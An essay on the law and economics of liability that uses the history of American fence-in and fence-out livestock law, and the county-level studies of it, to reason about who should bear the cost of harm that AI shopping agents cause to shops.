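Driving 10,000 miles a year makes an accident about ten times as likely as driving 1,000, according to *Sharing Residual Liability*, but courts don't usually ask whether a careful driver's trip was worth making. Shavell says this is because they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive, which they are poorly placed to do. A court could probably judge whether a deployer had tested its agent properly, but would find it much harder to judge whether the deployer should have run 20,000 agents instead of 50,000.

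The same problem affects anything else that courts leave out when they judge reasonable care. Shavell's example is research into safety technology. If courts look only at whether a firm used existing safeguards, a negligence rule gives the firm too little reason to invent better ones. For AI developers, whose methods for controlling agents are still imperfect, this may matter more than the number of agents.

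When the injurer sells a service, liability also changes the price. Shavell imagines careful taxi drivers who owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit. Their fares can leave out the cost of these accidents, so people take too many taxis. Strict liability would add the expected cost of accidents to the fare. Strict liability would also make AI agents more expensive, and users might stop giving them tasks that aren't worth the risk to other people.

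Strict liability has a matching weakness because it can encourage victims to expose too much to harm. Coase used the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks. If the railway must pay farmers the market price for burnt crops, the farmers don't care whether their crops burn. They will plant land beside the track that they would otherwise have left empty, and the fires will destroy more. In Coase's example, a second daily train would earn the railway an extra $100 a year but cost $50 to run and burn another $60 of crops, even without the extra planting. Although the running costs and crop damage exceed the train's earnings, Coase showed that, with suitable numbers, society would do better not to make the railway pay.

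Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the efficient level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Other arrangements could, such as making injurers pay the state while victims bear their own losses, but victims would then receive no compensation.

A fence-out rule is close to a standard rule in this theory, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays only if the victim took reasonable care. In a fence-out rule, a lawful fence counts as that care. The important difference is that Shavell assumes courts require only as much care as is worth its cost, while a fence statute may require three strands of barbed wire even around a field where the wire costs more than the corn is worth.

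Shavell argues that strict liability is better when controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's. This helps explain why the law applies it to owners of wild animals. Keeping a tiger is unusual and dangerous, while the people it might hurt are usually just going about their lives. A shop with a website is also going about its ordinary business, which favours strict liability for harm caused by AI agents. But running an agent is becoming ordinary too, and courts have generally imposed strict liability only on activities that are both uncommon and dangerous. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon.

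The 1980 analysis leaves out the costs of running the legal system, and Shavell acknowledged that it could not explain why negligence is the dominant rule in practice. Strict liability might produce more disputes, but each may be simpler because the court must measure the harm without also working out how much care would have been reasonable. That advantage shrinks if the court must also judge the victim's care.

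### Centner and Griffin's model

Centner and Griffin (1998), in *Externalities from Roaming Livestock*, applied this kind of reasoning to fence law. In their model, a rancher chooses how many animals to keep, and a neighbour, usually a crop farmer, chooses how intensively to farm. The neighbour decides how much of the boundary to fence under fence-out, and the rancher decides under fence-in. Each tries to maximise profit, taking account of what the other does.

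| | Fence-out | Fence-in |
|---|---|---|
| Rancher's profit | Profit from the ranch itself, plus free grazing next door, minus damages when cattle break through a sound fence | Profit from the ranch itself, minus fencing, minus damages for any trespass, less whatever the grazing was worth |
| Neighbour's profit | Profit from the crops, minus fencing, minus crop losses without compensation | Profit from the crops, minus crop losses, plus damages from the rancher |

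Both also have transaction costs under either rule.

If a state switches from fence-out to fence-in, the rancher ends up poorer and the neighbour richer. The rancher has to pay for the fence and for the grazing he used to get free. He will probably keep fewer animals, and a ranch that was barely profitable may close. The neighbour will probably farm more, and some land that wasn't worth farming will become worth it.

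Neither rule therefore makes both the farmer and the rancher better off. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain from changing it without someone else losing. Both fence rules meet that standard, so a legislature can't use it to choose between them. Centner and Griffin turn to a looser test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. In practice, this means choosing the rule with the larger total profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that fence-in raises the farmer's profit from $20,000 to $35,000 and cuts the rancher's from $50,000 to $40,000. Total profit rises by $5,000, so a legislature using this test would choose fence-in, even though it leaves the rancher $10,000 worse off.

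Centner and Griffin also argue that fence-out leads to lower fencing costs where ranching dominates, and that fence-in does where farming dominates. The boundary between a farm and a ranch is the same length whoever fences it, but the rule affects how many farms and ranches there are. In ranching country, fence-in encourages new farms because ranchers pay for the fences, and each new farm adds a lot of boundary to fence because it is likely to have ranches on every side. In farming country, fence-out encourages new ranches, which are likely to have farms on every side.

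As farming and other uses of land become more valuable than grazing, fence-in replaces fence-out as the rule that produces the larger total profit. This fits the broad history of American fence law, but the fit is weak evidence for the model because Centner and Griffin already knew the history and did not estimate anyone's actual profits.

The model is hard to apply to AI because a field can't be both pasture and cropland, while a website can serve people and agents at once. More agents do not mean fewer shops, and the argument about the length of boundaries has no clear equivalent online. If the model did apply, it might imply that the law should start with fence-in and move to fence-out as agents take over more online business. This would reverse the change in livestock law, since ranching lost ground to farming whereas agents are becoming more common.

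Several states make neighbours split the cost of a fence, often half each. In the model, this reduces total profit because the neighbours spend time and money collecting each other's share, and because a rancher who pays only half the price builds more fence than is worth the full price. Centner and Griffin conclude that, for efficiency, whoever decides on the fence should pay for all of it, though they accept that fairness could justify sharing. A scheme that made shops pay for part of a deployer's safeguards would also add collection costs and lead the deployer to buy more safeguards than are worth their full price.

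### Safeguards for agents and defences for shops

The least-cost avoider can change with the number of potential victims. In a hypothetical example, unchecked shopping agents do $5 million of harm to small shops each year. The deployer could install safeguards for $1 million a year, or each shop could install defences, such as a cap on orders, for $300 a year. Either measure would stop 90% of the harm, leaving $500,000.

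| Shops exposed | Nobody acts | Deployer acts | Shops act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $5m | $1m + $0.5m = $1.5m | $3m + $0.5m = $3.5m |
| 500 | $5m | $1m + $0.5m = $1.5m | $0.15m + $0.5m = $0.65m |

The deployer should act if there are 10,000 shops, but the shops should act if there are only 500, even when the total harm is the same. The threshold is about 3,333 shops, where the shops' combined defences cost as much as the deployer's safeguards.

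The wrong rule would still lead to protection here, but at too high a cost. Suppose 10,000 shops have to protect themselves. Each expects to lose $500 a year and can reduce that loss by $450 by spending $300, so all of them buy defences. They would do better to pay the deployer $100 each for its safeguards, but somebody would have to organise them, and many would hope to benefit without paying. The deal would save each shop $200, so it would not be worthwhile if organising it cost more than that per shop.

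Now suppose the law makes the deployer pay when only 500 shops are exposed. The deployer could pay each shop $300 to install defences instead of spending $1 million on its own safeguards. This would save $850,000, so the deal would be worthwhile unless arranging it cost more than $1,700 a shop. In this example, a mistaken fence-in rule is easier to bargain around than a mistaken fence-out rule, which supports Calabresi and Melamed's advice for uncertain cases.

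The comparison depends on how many separate defences people have to buy, which may be far fewer than the number of shops. If all 10,000 shops sold through one online marketplace that could protect them for $400,000, the total would be $900,000 and the marketplace should act. Similarly, if fifty deployers each needed $1 million of safeguards, but the developer of the underlying model could build them in once for $3 million, the developer would be a much cheaper avoider than the deployers.

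### What the example assumes

The example assumes that everyone knows the costs. A real deployer might not know whether 2,000 or 5,000 shops were exposed, and the two figures give opposite answers. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) examines cases where courts decide after an accident who the least-cost avoider was, but the parties could not have known beforehand. In one example, two barges are heading for a collision that either operator could prevent by changing course. The operator who turns bears the full cost of turning, but both avoid the risk of paying for a collision. Each is therefore tempted to rely on the other, and both take too little care.

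Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer that regulators fine people for taking too little care, whether or not an accident happens, but they assume an ideal regulator. A fence rule removes some of the uncertainty differently, by settling in advance who will pay. However, it will sometimes put the loss on the wrong party, and Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that always putting the whole loss on one party is not necessarily best.

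The example also assumes that the deployer can pay. A company with only $800,000 won't spend $1 million to avoid owing $5 million.

Finally, the example leaves out the possibility that both sides should act. Shavell points out that a single least-cost avoider assumes either party can prevent the accident alone. Here, each side's safeguards stop only 90% of the harm. If they fail independently, using both lets through 1%. With 10,000 shops and $5 million in unchecked harm, the total cost of safeguards and remaining harm would be $4.05 million with both, compared with $1.5 million with the deployer's alone. But if the unchecked harm were $50 million, using both would reduce the total from $6 million to $4.5 million.

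In that case, the best rule would give both sides a reason to take precautions. Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence does this in theory, if courts set the right standard of care for the shops. A fence-out rule could also do this if the digital "lawful fence" were cheap and worth having, since the deployer would still be liable for any harm its agent caused despite the fence.

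This analysis assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but they may not. An agent that gets past its deployer's checks because its orders look normal may get past the shop's checks for the same reason. If the two always failed together, the shops' defences would add no protection beyond the deployer's, and using both in the $50 million case would cost $9 million. One safeguard can also depend on another to work. For example, a deployer's instruction to obey a shop's limit on orders works only if the shop has published a limit that the agent can read.

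## County comparisons on the Great Plains and in California

American legislatures gave neighbouring counties different livestock rules, so economists can check whether bargaining cancelled out the law's effect on what people produced. If it didn't, counties that switched to fence-in rules should have ended up with more farming.

As with Alabama's cotton counties, a simple comparison of fence-in and fence-out counties can't separate the law's effect from the reasons for adopting it. Comparing changes over time is better. Suppose farms cover half the land in each of two neighbouring counties, both under fence-out. One switches to fence-in, and ten years later farms cover 60% of its land and 56% of its neighbour's. The neighbour's 6-point rise is an estimate of what would have happened without the switch, so the estimated effect of the law is the other 4 points. This method, called difference-in-differences,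 works only if farmland would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both counties.

### Neighbouring counties on the Plains

The largest study of this kind is *Fence Laws*, by Jingyi Huang, an economist at Brandeis University. It records every county-level change of fence law in eight Great Plains states from their first legislative sessions to 1930, and compares adjacent counties with different laws. Adjacent counties usually have similar soil, rainfall and distance to market, so large differences between them are less likely to have natural causes.

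Shifting liability from farmers to livestock owners increased farm acreage, the total value of output and investment in machinery. The extra output came from farming more land. Huang detected no effect on average productivity or on how concentrated land ownership was.

When a county instead made farmers bear more of the loss, people bought a smaller share of its land with cash. Homesteading, in which settlers earned public land by living on it and farming it, did not change. Perhaps cash buyers could more easily go elsewhere, though Huang's result doesn't establish the reason.

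The study is still a working paper, and its results have changed between versions. An earlier version found that fence-in increased farmland relative to county size by 13.4% and the share of improved farmland (land that farmers had ploughed, cleared or otherwise prepared) by 18.3%. It also found higher corn yields. The version Huang presented in May 2024 at Northwestern University's *Seminar in Economic History* (2024) found no detectable change in average productivity. Both versions found that fence-in increased farmland and total output, so that result is safer to rely on, with 13.4% as a rough guide to the size of the farmland increase.

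The earlier version also found no rise in land values, which is odd because buyers should pay more for farmland if a rule makes farming more profitable. The gain in profit may have been too small to show up in prices, or the land may have lost some of its value for grazing.

Comparing neighbouring counties can also overstate the law's effect, because settlers can move between them. Suppose two counties would each have attracted 100 new farms, but the law leads ten families to choose the fence-in county over the one next door. The counties end up with 110 and 90 farms, a difference of 20, although the law hasn't increased the total. Some of the effect Huang found could be relocation of this kind.

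### Wheat in California

California's legislature changed its animal trespass rules far more often than the state's few famous statutes suggest. Vogel (1987), in *The Coase Theorem and California Animal Trespass Law*, counted at least 150 laws between 1851 and 1890 that altered the rules in farmers' favour. Ellickson counted 14, but he covered a shorter period and included only county fencing statutes.

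Farm output grew enormously once these laws began to take effect in the 1860s. Wheat spread through the valleys, and ranchers moved their cattle up into the foothills. Vogel also estimated the link between the laws and crop output statistically. Several of the variables for legal change had significant effects, all positive.

Vogel's explanation is that bargaining was harder for farmers than for ranchers. Under fence-out, a farmer who wanted to keep cattle away had to make a deal with every rancher whose animals might come. Suppose there are twenty such ranchers and the farmer pays nineteen of them $5 each. If the twentieth rancher's cattle eat the wheat, the farmer has wasted $95, so he has little reason to pay any of them. Under fence-in, a rancher only has to deal with the farmers whose land his cattle are likely to reach, and each deal is worth something even if the others fail.

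This explanation applies fairly well to AI agents. Paying nineteen deployers to keep their agents away doesn't help a small shop if a twentieth deployer's agent can do the same damage.

The statistical evidence is less convincing than the explanation, because much else was changing in California. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, studied the state's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, when property rights in land were extremely uncertain. A farmer who might lose the land has little reason to plough it, whatever the fence law. If titles became more secure while the trespass laws were changing, that security may have caused some of the growth that Vogel credits to the laws. Legislators may also have changed the rules first where wheat was already spreading.

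Vogel argued that the results refuted the general applicability of the Coase theorem. That goes too far, since the theorem assumes that bargaining costs nothing and Vogel's own explanation is that it was expensive. The results are still evidence against expecting neighbours to bargain around a bad rule, although Ellickson, in interviews in Shasta County a century later, found that the law had little effect on how neighbours dealt with stray cattle.

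### Why half of Kansas kept the fence law

To measure a law's effect, researchers have to know why some places adopted it and others didn't. Kansas is a good place to study this because every county could choose its own livestock rule from 1872 onward, and the state took a detailed agricultural census in 1875. Sanchez and Nugent (2000), in *Fence Laws vs. Herd Laws*, used that census to test several explanations for the counties' choices. About half the counties had kept the fence law (fence-out), and the rest had adopted the herd law (fence-in). Barbed wire can't explain the split because it didn't reach Kansas until later.

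The 1998 working paper version of *Fence Laws vs. Herd Laws* found an important division between producers of corn and cattle on one side and wheat farmers on the other. It questioned the role of population density in the usual account, in which farmers opposed ranchers and fence-in won as the population grew. The division makes sense if many corn growers also fed corn to their own cattle. Under the fence law, they lost some corn to other people's animals but could graze their own cattle for free, whereas farmers who grew only wheat had crop losses without that benefit.

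Trees mattered as well. Peters notes that north-eastern and east-central Kansas, where they were fairly plentiful, favoured the fence law. Farmers there could split their own rails, so having to fence was less of a burden.

Herd-law counties therefore had fewer trees and probably more wheat before the law had any effect. If wheat then had a few good years, these counties would outperform the fence-law counties, and the herd law would seem to be the reason. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a county may have switched when its farmers were already doing well. Similarly, a state that makes AI deployers strictly liable may be one where businesses were already unusually worried about agents, or unusually well defended against them.

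### The cost of enclosing a farm

In the 1870s, fencing was a large part of the cost of starting a farm. A standard homestead was 160 acres. A square one measured half a mile on each side, so its boundary was two miles, or 640 rods. *Barbed Wire* (Hornbeck 2010) collects fencing prices for Iowa, which can be used to calculate the cost of enclosing the whole homestead.

| Fence in Iowa | Cost per rod | Cost of 640 rods |
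|---|---|---|
| Wood, 1871 | $0.91 to $1.31 | $582 to $838 |
| Barbed wire, 1874 | $0.60 | $384 |
| Barbed wire, 1885 | Under $0.30 | Under $192 |

Barbed wire also saved labor. At the rates Hornbeck quotes for 1880, a farmer needed about 51 days to put up 640 rods of barbed wire, compared with 128 days for a board fence and 256 for a zigzag Virginia rail fence. Prices varied by place, and in Indiana barbed wire still cost $0.75 a rod in 1880.

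Few farmers had to pay for the full 640 rods at once, because neighbours could share a boundary and a farmer could enclose only the crops. But smaller fields cost more per acre to fence. A square 40-acre field needs 320 rods, half as much as a square 160-acre field. A settler who started by ploughing and fencing 40 acres therefore paid twice as much per acre as one who could enclose all 160.

In 1872, America's fences were worth about as much as all its livestock, and repairing them cost more each year than all levels of government collected in taxes.

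An Iowa farmer under fence-out had to spend up to $838 on wooden fences that a well-enforced fence-in rule would have made unnecessary. By 1885, that expense had fallen to less than $192. As fences became cheaper, farmers had less reason to fight over who should build them. Hornbeck notes that the Kansas State Board of Agriculture stopped reporting the details of counties' herd-law decisions after 1880 and stopped listing which law each county had after 1884.

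### Barbed wire and the treeless counties

Joseph Glidden, an Illinois farmer, patented the most successful design for barbed wire in 1874. Americans produced about five tons of it that year, 40,000 tons in 1880 and 200,000 tons in 1900. The price fell from $20 per hundred pounds in 1874 to $1.80 in 1897, largely because steel became cheaper and manufacturers improved their methods.

Hornbeck used the arrival of barbed wire to measure what cheap fencing did for farms. Wire was a much bigger improvement for a farmer on bare prairie than for one with a woodlot nearby, so it should have helped counties with few trees the most. Settlers typically bought five or ten acres of woodland and hauled timber home, sometimes from fifteen miles away. Hornbeck estimated that a county needed to be roughly 4% woodland for every homestead to have such a plot.

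The study follows 377 counties in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, Minnesota, Texas and Colorado through every census from 1870 to 1920. Hornbeck first checked prices in Kansas and found that rail fences cost more where there was less woodland, while wire cost about the same everywhere. The study mainly compares counties with no woodland to counties in the same state with 6% woodland.

From 1880 to 1900, the improved share of farmland rose by 19 percentage points more in the treeless counties than in those with 6% woodland. The census did not count land as improved merely because it was fenced. Crop productivity rose by 23% more from 1880 to 1890, although a little of that gain had disappeared by 1900. Farmland also became more valuable, and Hornbeck estimates the gain to farmers in the sample counties at $103 million, or about 0.9% of the American economy in 1880.

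The timing supports the idea that wire was the cause. During the 1870s, the improved share of farmland grew at about the same rate in both groups. The treeless counties caught up quickly between 1880 and 1900, while farmers were switching to wire, and stopped gaining once nearly all new fences were made of it. Counties with 6% woodland gained little on counties with 12%, as one would expect if both had enough timber for fences.

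The differences between crops support this too. Cattle ruin corn and wheat by trampling them, but hay stands up to cattle much better before harvest. Productivity for the five vulnerable grain crops rose 29% more in the treeless counties, while hay productivity didn't improve. Better weather or richer soil would probably have helped hay as well.

Some doubts remain because counties with fewer trees tended to lie further west, where settlement was expanding anyway. When Hornbeck allows for distance west, the result for improved farmland barely changes, but the estimated effect on how much land people settled in the 1880s falls by about half and is no longer statistically clear. The census also recorded harvests only once a decade, and 1879 was an unusually bad year for wheat, but not for corn, in treeless parts of Kansas, so some of the later gain in wheat may have been a recovery.

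Wire also helped farmers control their own cattle, which would make a farm more productive even if it had no neighbours. Hornbeck thinks this mattered less, because the treeless counties did not gain more cattle in the 1880s and increasingly specialised in either crops or livestock. If wire had mainly made it easier to keep both on one farm, mixed farming should have increased.

### What the herd laws achieved before wire

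Hornbeck also examined whether changing the law had the same effect as barbed wire. If a fence-in rule lets farmers do without fences, it should help most where fences cost the most. Hornbeck dates Nebraska's statewide herd law to 1871, several years before barbed wire was widely available. In Kansas, Hornbeck compared counties that had adopted the herd law by 1880 with those that had not.

The table gives the differences in growth, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the counties the law should have helped grew more slowly than the others.

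| Comparison | 1870 to 1880 | 1880 to 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska, no woodland against 6%: improved share of farmland | −22 | +29 |
| Nebraska, no woodland against 6%: improved share of all land | −24 | +18 |
| Kansas, herd law against fence law: improved share of farmland | −6 | +20 |
| Kansas, herd law against fence law: improved share of all land | +3 | +11 |
| Kansas, herd law against fence law: farms' share of all land | +26 | −7 |

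Land improvement accelerated only in the second decade, when barbed wire arrived. Hornbeck concludes that without physical barriers, formal laws gave farmers little protection from roaming livestock. The suggested reason is that on the frontier it was difficult to monitor damage and make livestock owners pay for it.

These tests are weaker than the test of wire. Nebraska's law covered the whole state, so if it helped wooded and treeless counties equally, comparing them would not reveal the effect. Treeless counties across the six states also fell behind by about 9 percentage points in the 1870s in the share of all land that was improved, which suggests that something besides Nebraska's law was slowing their development.

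In Kansas, the estimated effect of the herd law is a 3-point gain in the improved share of all land, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 9. Sparsely wooded counties in Hornbeck's sample had improved about a quarter of their land by 1880, so raising that share by a fifth would have added 5 points. Hornbeck's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

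Land in farms grew by 26 points more in the herd-law counties during the 1870s (last row of the table), which also casts some doubt on the view that the law did nothing. Hornbeck suggests that the counties filling up with settlers were the ones that managed to pass the law, and Sanchez and Nugent's work confirms that counties did not choose at random. But the law may also have attracted some of those settlers. New farms start out as raw prairie, so an influx of them would lower the improved share of farmland even if every farmer was better off.

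Hornbeck also tests the effect of a statewide Kansas herd law, which he dates to 1889. It apparently brought no benefit to the counties it newly covered. Rush County and Peters both date the statewide law to 1929. If they are right, the law did not change in 1889, and the test is of no use.

### Did law or cheap fencing matter more?

Huang found that fence-in rules increased farming, while Hornbeck found that herd laws had little effect and barbed wire had a large one. The evidence for barbed wire is stronger because the wire arrived for reasons unrelated to which counties were about to prosper, its effects appeared and stopped when expected if wire was the cause, and they showed up in the crops that cattle damage. Counties chose their own laws, which makes the effect of the law harder to isolate, and Huang's results are not yet final. Nobody has measured both effects in the same counties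 over the same years, so the exact difference in their size is unknown.

Both findings can be true, because Hornbeck's tests of the law mostly concern the 1870s, while Huang's data run to 1930. In the 1870s, a rancher on bare prairie who became liable for his cattle had no cheap way to enclose them and had to pay herders. Once wire made fencing cheap, he could obey the law at a reasonable price. A fence-in rule may therefore have worked better in the later period, even though farmers needed it less by then. No study has tested this directly.

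The herd law and barbed wire may also have affected different decisions. In Huang's later version, the law brought more land into farming without making the average acre more productive. Hornbeck's firmest results are about farmers using their land better. A settler might choose a county because its law promised compensation, but still hesitate to plant corn until a fence could keep the cattle out. The Kansas figures for the 1870s fit this, with many more farms in the herd-law counties but little extra improvement, though they also fit Hornbeck's explanation.

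On the Plains and in California, the livestock rule probably had some effect on what people produced, but a smaller one than the price of protection. There are also county comparisons for the South, including Kantor's estimates for Georgia in *Politics and Property Rights*.

### What carries over to AI agents

These studies measure crops, land and money, but not how often cattle trespassed, how much they destroyed, or whether anyone was hurt. Damage can rise along with farming. If a fence-in rule halves the chance that cattle get into any given field but farmers plant three times as many fields, total damage rises by half. Everyone might still be better off, but that wouldn't show that fence-in prevents accidents. Huang and Vogel therefore don't provide evidence that strict liability will make AI agents safer.

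In these studies, farmers, who were the people at risk of harm, put more land to use when law or wire fencing gave them better protection. By analogy, making deployers pay for harm their agents cause might lead more small shops to sell online, or let them accept orders from agents without worrying about each one. The county studies can't show whether that gain would be worth the cost to deployers of software agents.

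The county comparisons also give a reason to be careful with accident counts. Hornbeck cites research that found little violence between farmers and ranchers on the Plains, largely because farmers gave way and settled elsewhere. A count of violent incidents would have made the fence-out rule look harmless because it would have left out the farms that people never started. If few shops report harm from AI agents, agents may rarely cause any, or the most vulnerable shops may have blocked them or gone offline.

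Barbed wire suggests that cheap defences could do more for third parties than a change in liability. A farmer with a good fence didn't have to identify the cow's owner, go to court or collect a debt. If someone invented an equally cheap and reliable way for websites to limit what agents do, the choice between fence-in and fence-out might matter much less, as it did for an Iowa farmer when the price of a fence fell from $838 to $192.

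However, cattle in 1900 were no better at getting through a fence than cattle in 1880, so wire kept working as it got cheaper. AI agents are improving quickly, and a defence that stops this year's agents may not stop next year's. Wire also kept out every cow, as farmers wanted, while most shops want to admit some agents and refuse others. It is therefore risky to assume that digital defences will get cheaper the way wire did.

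Hornbeck's point about enforcement is more worrying for supporters of fence-in. If herd laws failed in the 1870s because farmers couldn't catch the cattle or collect damages, a similar rule for AI could fail wherever victims can't trace an agent to its deployer. Hornbeck didn't measure enforcement, so this is only a plausible explanation of a weak effect. But it suggests that a legislature that adopts strict liability for agents should also require them to be traceable, as branded cattle were.

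A proper test would need places with different rules for AI agents and records from before and after the rules changed. American states could provide the different rules, but the comparison would be messier than it was for counties. A Kansas cow usually did its damage near home, whereas a household's agent in one state can place 400 orders with a shop in another. A deployer may also use the same safeguards everywhere because it can't easily build a separate agent for each state. If the strictest state's rule changes how agents behave in all fifty, comparing states will show no effect even though the rule worked.

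Without this kind of evidence, researchers can try simulations. In *Neither Consent nor Property*, Zhang and Zhu (2025) modeled the market for AI data to compare rules based on consent, immunity and liability, and based the simulated participants' behavior on fieldwork from 2022 to 2025. They argue that regulators currently choose between such rules by intuition. Their model covers data trading rather than accidents caused by agents, but a similar model could cover accidents. Building one would be quicker than waiting decades for census returns, though its accuracy would depend on whether real shops and deployers behave as the model assumes.

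## Georgia's fence elections and who paid for the change

Farm output can rise after a county adopts a fence-in rule, as it did on the Great Plains, while some residents become poorer. In Georgia, many people who expected the change to hurt them could vote on it, and for years they mostly defeated it.

Georgia's fence-out rule dated from 1755. Most land in the South was still unfenced when the Civil War ended, so a family that owned no land could raise cows and hogs on other people's land. Reformers wanted a fence-in rule, known as a stock law. Voters chose between "fence" and "no fence" on the ballot. "No fence" meant the stock law, because farmers would no longer need fences around their crops.

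### From county votes to acts of the legislature

In 1870, a coalition of Black interests and those of the upcountry, Georgia's hilly north, defeated a bill to let each county decide whether owners had to fence in their livestock. The legislature passed such a bill two years later, when white Democrats were back in control. According to *Mathis v. Jones*, owners in counties that voted for the stock law were liable for all the damage their animals did.

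Planters wanted only landowners to vote in the fence elections, but the legislature let every voter take part. *Race and Property After the Civil War* (Brian Sawers, 2018) attributes this to the power of poor whites. Only a dozen counties adopted the stock law over the next decade.

In 1881, the legislature let militia districts, which were subdivisions of counties, hold their own votes on the stock law. A district could then adopt the law even if the rest of the county disagreed.

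The election rules also favoured the stock law. Places that voted "fence" could vote again later, but a Georgia court explained in *Newton v. Ferrill* that a vote for "no fence" was permanent. If the stock law had a 30% chance of winning each election, independent of the other results, it would have an 83% chance of being adopted within five elections. A map of the places that adopted it may therefore exaggerate how many people wanted it.

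Landowners who lost a vote could sometimes persuade officials to move the boundary. In Polk County in 1889, the Cedartown district voted for the stock law, and the Rockmart district voted for "fence" a month later. The Supreme Court of Georgia's *Drummond v. Lowery* (1892) describes how county commissioners then let Lowery and several others transfer their plantations, on paper, from Rockmart to Cedartown. In 1891, commissioners moved land from the Esom Hill district, which had never adopted the stock law, into one that had. The defendants in *Hackney v. Leake* objected that only the people living in an area could vote the stock law in. One of them, Hackney, lived more than a mile from the stock-law district before the move and on its edge afterward.

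A cow that wandered from open range into a stock-law district could cost its owner money. The state code therefore required a lawful fence with gates wherever the two met, to be built within six months of the vote, according to *York v. Chastain*. Nobody built one around the 1122nd militia district in Carroll County. When Sarah Dover's cattle strayed onto land there, the landholder, Hensley, impounded them anyway, and the trial court in *Dover v. State* found her guilty of breaking the pound.

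The legislature often overruled voters in the Black Belt, the plantation region where much of Georgia's Black population lived. By 1889, 44 of the region's 64 counties had the stock law in at least part of their territory. Sawers reports that in more than half of those 44, the legislature imposed the law after voters chose to keep the open range. An act of September 1881 brought the stock law to Putnam County, where 76% of residents were Black. Outside the Black Belt, the legislature imposed the law in only three counties. By Kantor's count, the legislature had closed the range in 14 whole counties and in districts of 16 more by 1890.

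Open range lasted much longer in southern Georgia, until the middle of the 20th century, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Back then*.

### Why neighbours could not buy the change

In *Razorbacks, Ticky Cows, and the Closing of the Georgia Open Range*, the economist Shawn Kantor (1990) calculated what Georgians could expect to save under the stock law and found that it would have brought net benefits to specific regions of the state. Open range may still have been the better rule in the other regions, particularly where there was little cropland to protect. Kantor also concluded that the stock law sped up agricultural development.

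If the gains were larger than the losses, the winners could in principle have paid the losers to accept the change. In an invented district with 100 voters, forty are landowners who would each save $30 a year on fences, and sixty are landless people who would each lose $10 a year of grazing. Together, the landowners would gain $1,200 and the landless would lose $600. If bargaining were free, the landowners could pay each landless voter $12 a year and still be $480 ahead.

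Kantor gives three reasons why such deals didn't happen. First, landowners had an incentive to free ride, because each would like the others to pay. Second, people bargain strategically, and a landless voter who would lose $10 has good reason to claim he would lose $25. Third, the agreements were expensive to monitor and enforce. A landlord could promise his tenants free pasture before the election and take it back a year later, when they could no longer vote the open range back in.

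Elections didn't solve this problem. In the invented district, the stock law loses by 60 votes to 40, even though it would make the district $600 richer. Kantor found that majority rule generally failed in Georgia, including where the stock law would have been profitable. According to Kantor (1991), in *Property Rights and Dynamics of Institutional Change*, the legislature then adopted voting rules that guaranteed compensation for some of the expected losers, which made the stock law easier to pass.

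Only some of the losers got any compensation. The landowners in the example don't need to satisfy all sixty landless voters. If they provide pasture worth $12 a year to twenty-five of them, the stock law wins by 65 to 35. The landowners spend $300 and keep $900 of their savings, while the other thirty-five people lose $10 each and get nothing. Where the legislature imposed the stock law itself, landowners didn't need anyone's vote, so they had even less reason to compensate people.

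Kantor's finding explains how the stock law passed in places where voters had been rejecting it, but it doesn't show that the people who lost their grazing were as well off afterwards.

### Class, savings or control of labour

Historians disagree about why people fought so hard over fences. Steven Hahn's *The Roots of Southern Populism* (1983) presents the fight as a class conflict, in which planters and merchants tried to close the range while smallholders and tenants defended their common grazing. According to Kantor's *Supplanting the Roots of Southern Populism* (1995), Hahn's main electoral evidence is that support for open range in the 1880s correlated closely with support for the Populists, a party of discontented farmers, in the 1890s.

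People at the time talked about class too. One opponent said a vote for the stock law would be "proof of insanity for a poor man". Hahn found that supporters of the stock law used bribery, threats and ballot-box stuffing, which suggests they didn't expect to win by persuasion alone.

Kantor calls the two-class account "wrongly simple" and argues that people took sides according to what they stood to save or lose on fencing. A smallholder with a large cornfield and one cow might gain from the stock law, while his equally poor neighbour with ten hogs lost. In *Common Sense or Commonwealth?*, Kantor and Kousser (1993) tested Hahn's conclusions statistically against simulated models. They reported that the conclusions failed and that the two sides fought over material interests rather than culture. Kantor also denies that the fence fight explains much about Populism.

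Hahn complained that Kantor and Kousser had misrepresented him. The summary of their reply, *A Rejoinder* (1993), blames his complaint on an inability to understand statistics and a refusal to accept social scientific theory.

The two accounts seem to disagree less than the insults suggest. Free pasture is a material interest, so both predict that a landless tenant with hogs will vote to keep the range open. Kantor and Kousser's result counts against the claim that voters were defending a traditional way of life, but much less against the claim that the stock law took something valuable from poor people. The second claim is the one that matters for judging whether the law was fair.

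Sawers offers a third explanation, that planters wanted to control Black workers. After emancipation, planters needed labour but were unwilling to offer the pay and conditions that would attract it. People who could graze animals, hunt and fish on open land had less need to take these jobs. Frances Butler Leigh, a Georgia planter, complained that freed people who worked for whites, at $12 a month plus rations, lived no better than those who didn't. By closing off the land, planters could make the jobs more attractive without raising wages.

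Part of Sawers's evidence is timing. All-white legislatures in Alabama and Mississippi began closing the range in 1866. Racially integrated legislatures reopened it in several counties in the early 1870s, and closing resumed after white Democrats regained power. Changes in crop prices or fencing technology seem unlikely to have followed the same schedule.

In Alabama, 81% of Black residents lived in counties with some closed range, compared with 60% of all residents. The first southern counties to close the range had the largest Black populations, according to the abstract of an earlier quantitative study by Sawers, in Legal History Blog's *Sawers on Race and the Closed Range after Emancipation* (2012).

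Some planters said they wanted new trespass laws, which kept people off private land, to "keep the negroes more confined". According to the conference paper *Disappearing Hogs and Thieving Freedmen*, farm journals had argued before the war that penning livestock was more civilised, and in the late 1860s they began adding stereotypes of thieving freedmen to their appeals.

South Carolina's 1877 law barred landlords in closed areas from letting a sharecropper keep more than two head of livestock. This limit is especially hard to explain as a way to save on fences. If the only aim had been to protect crops, there would have been little reason to stop a landlord from letting a tenant keep a third cow in a well-fenced pasture.

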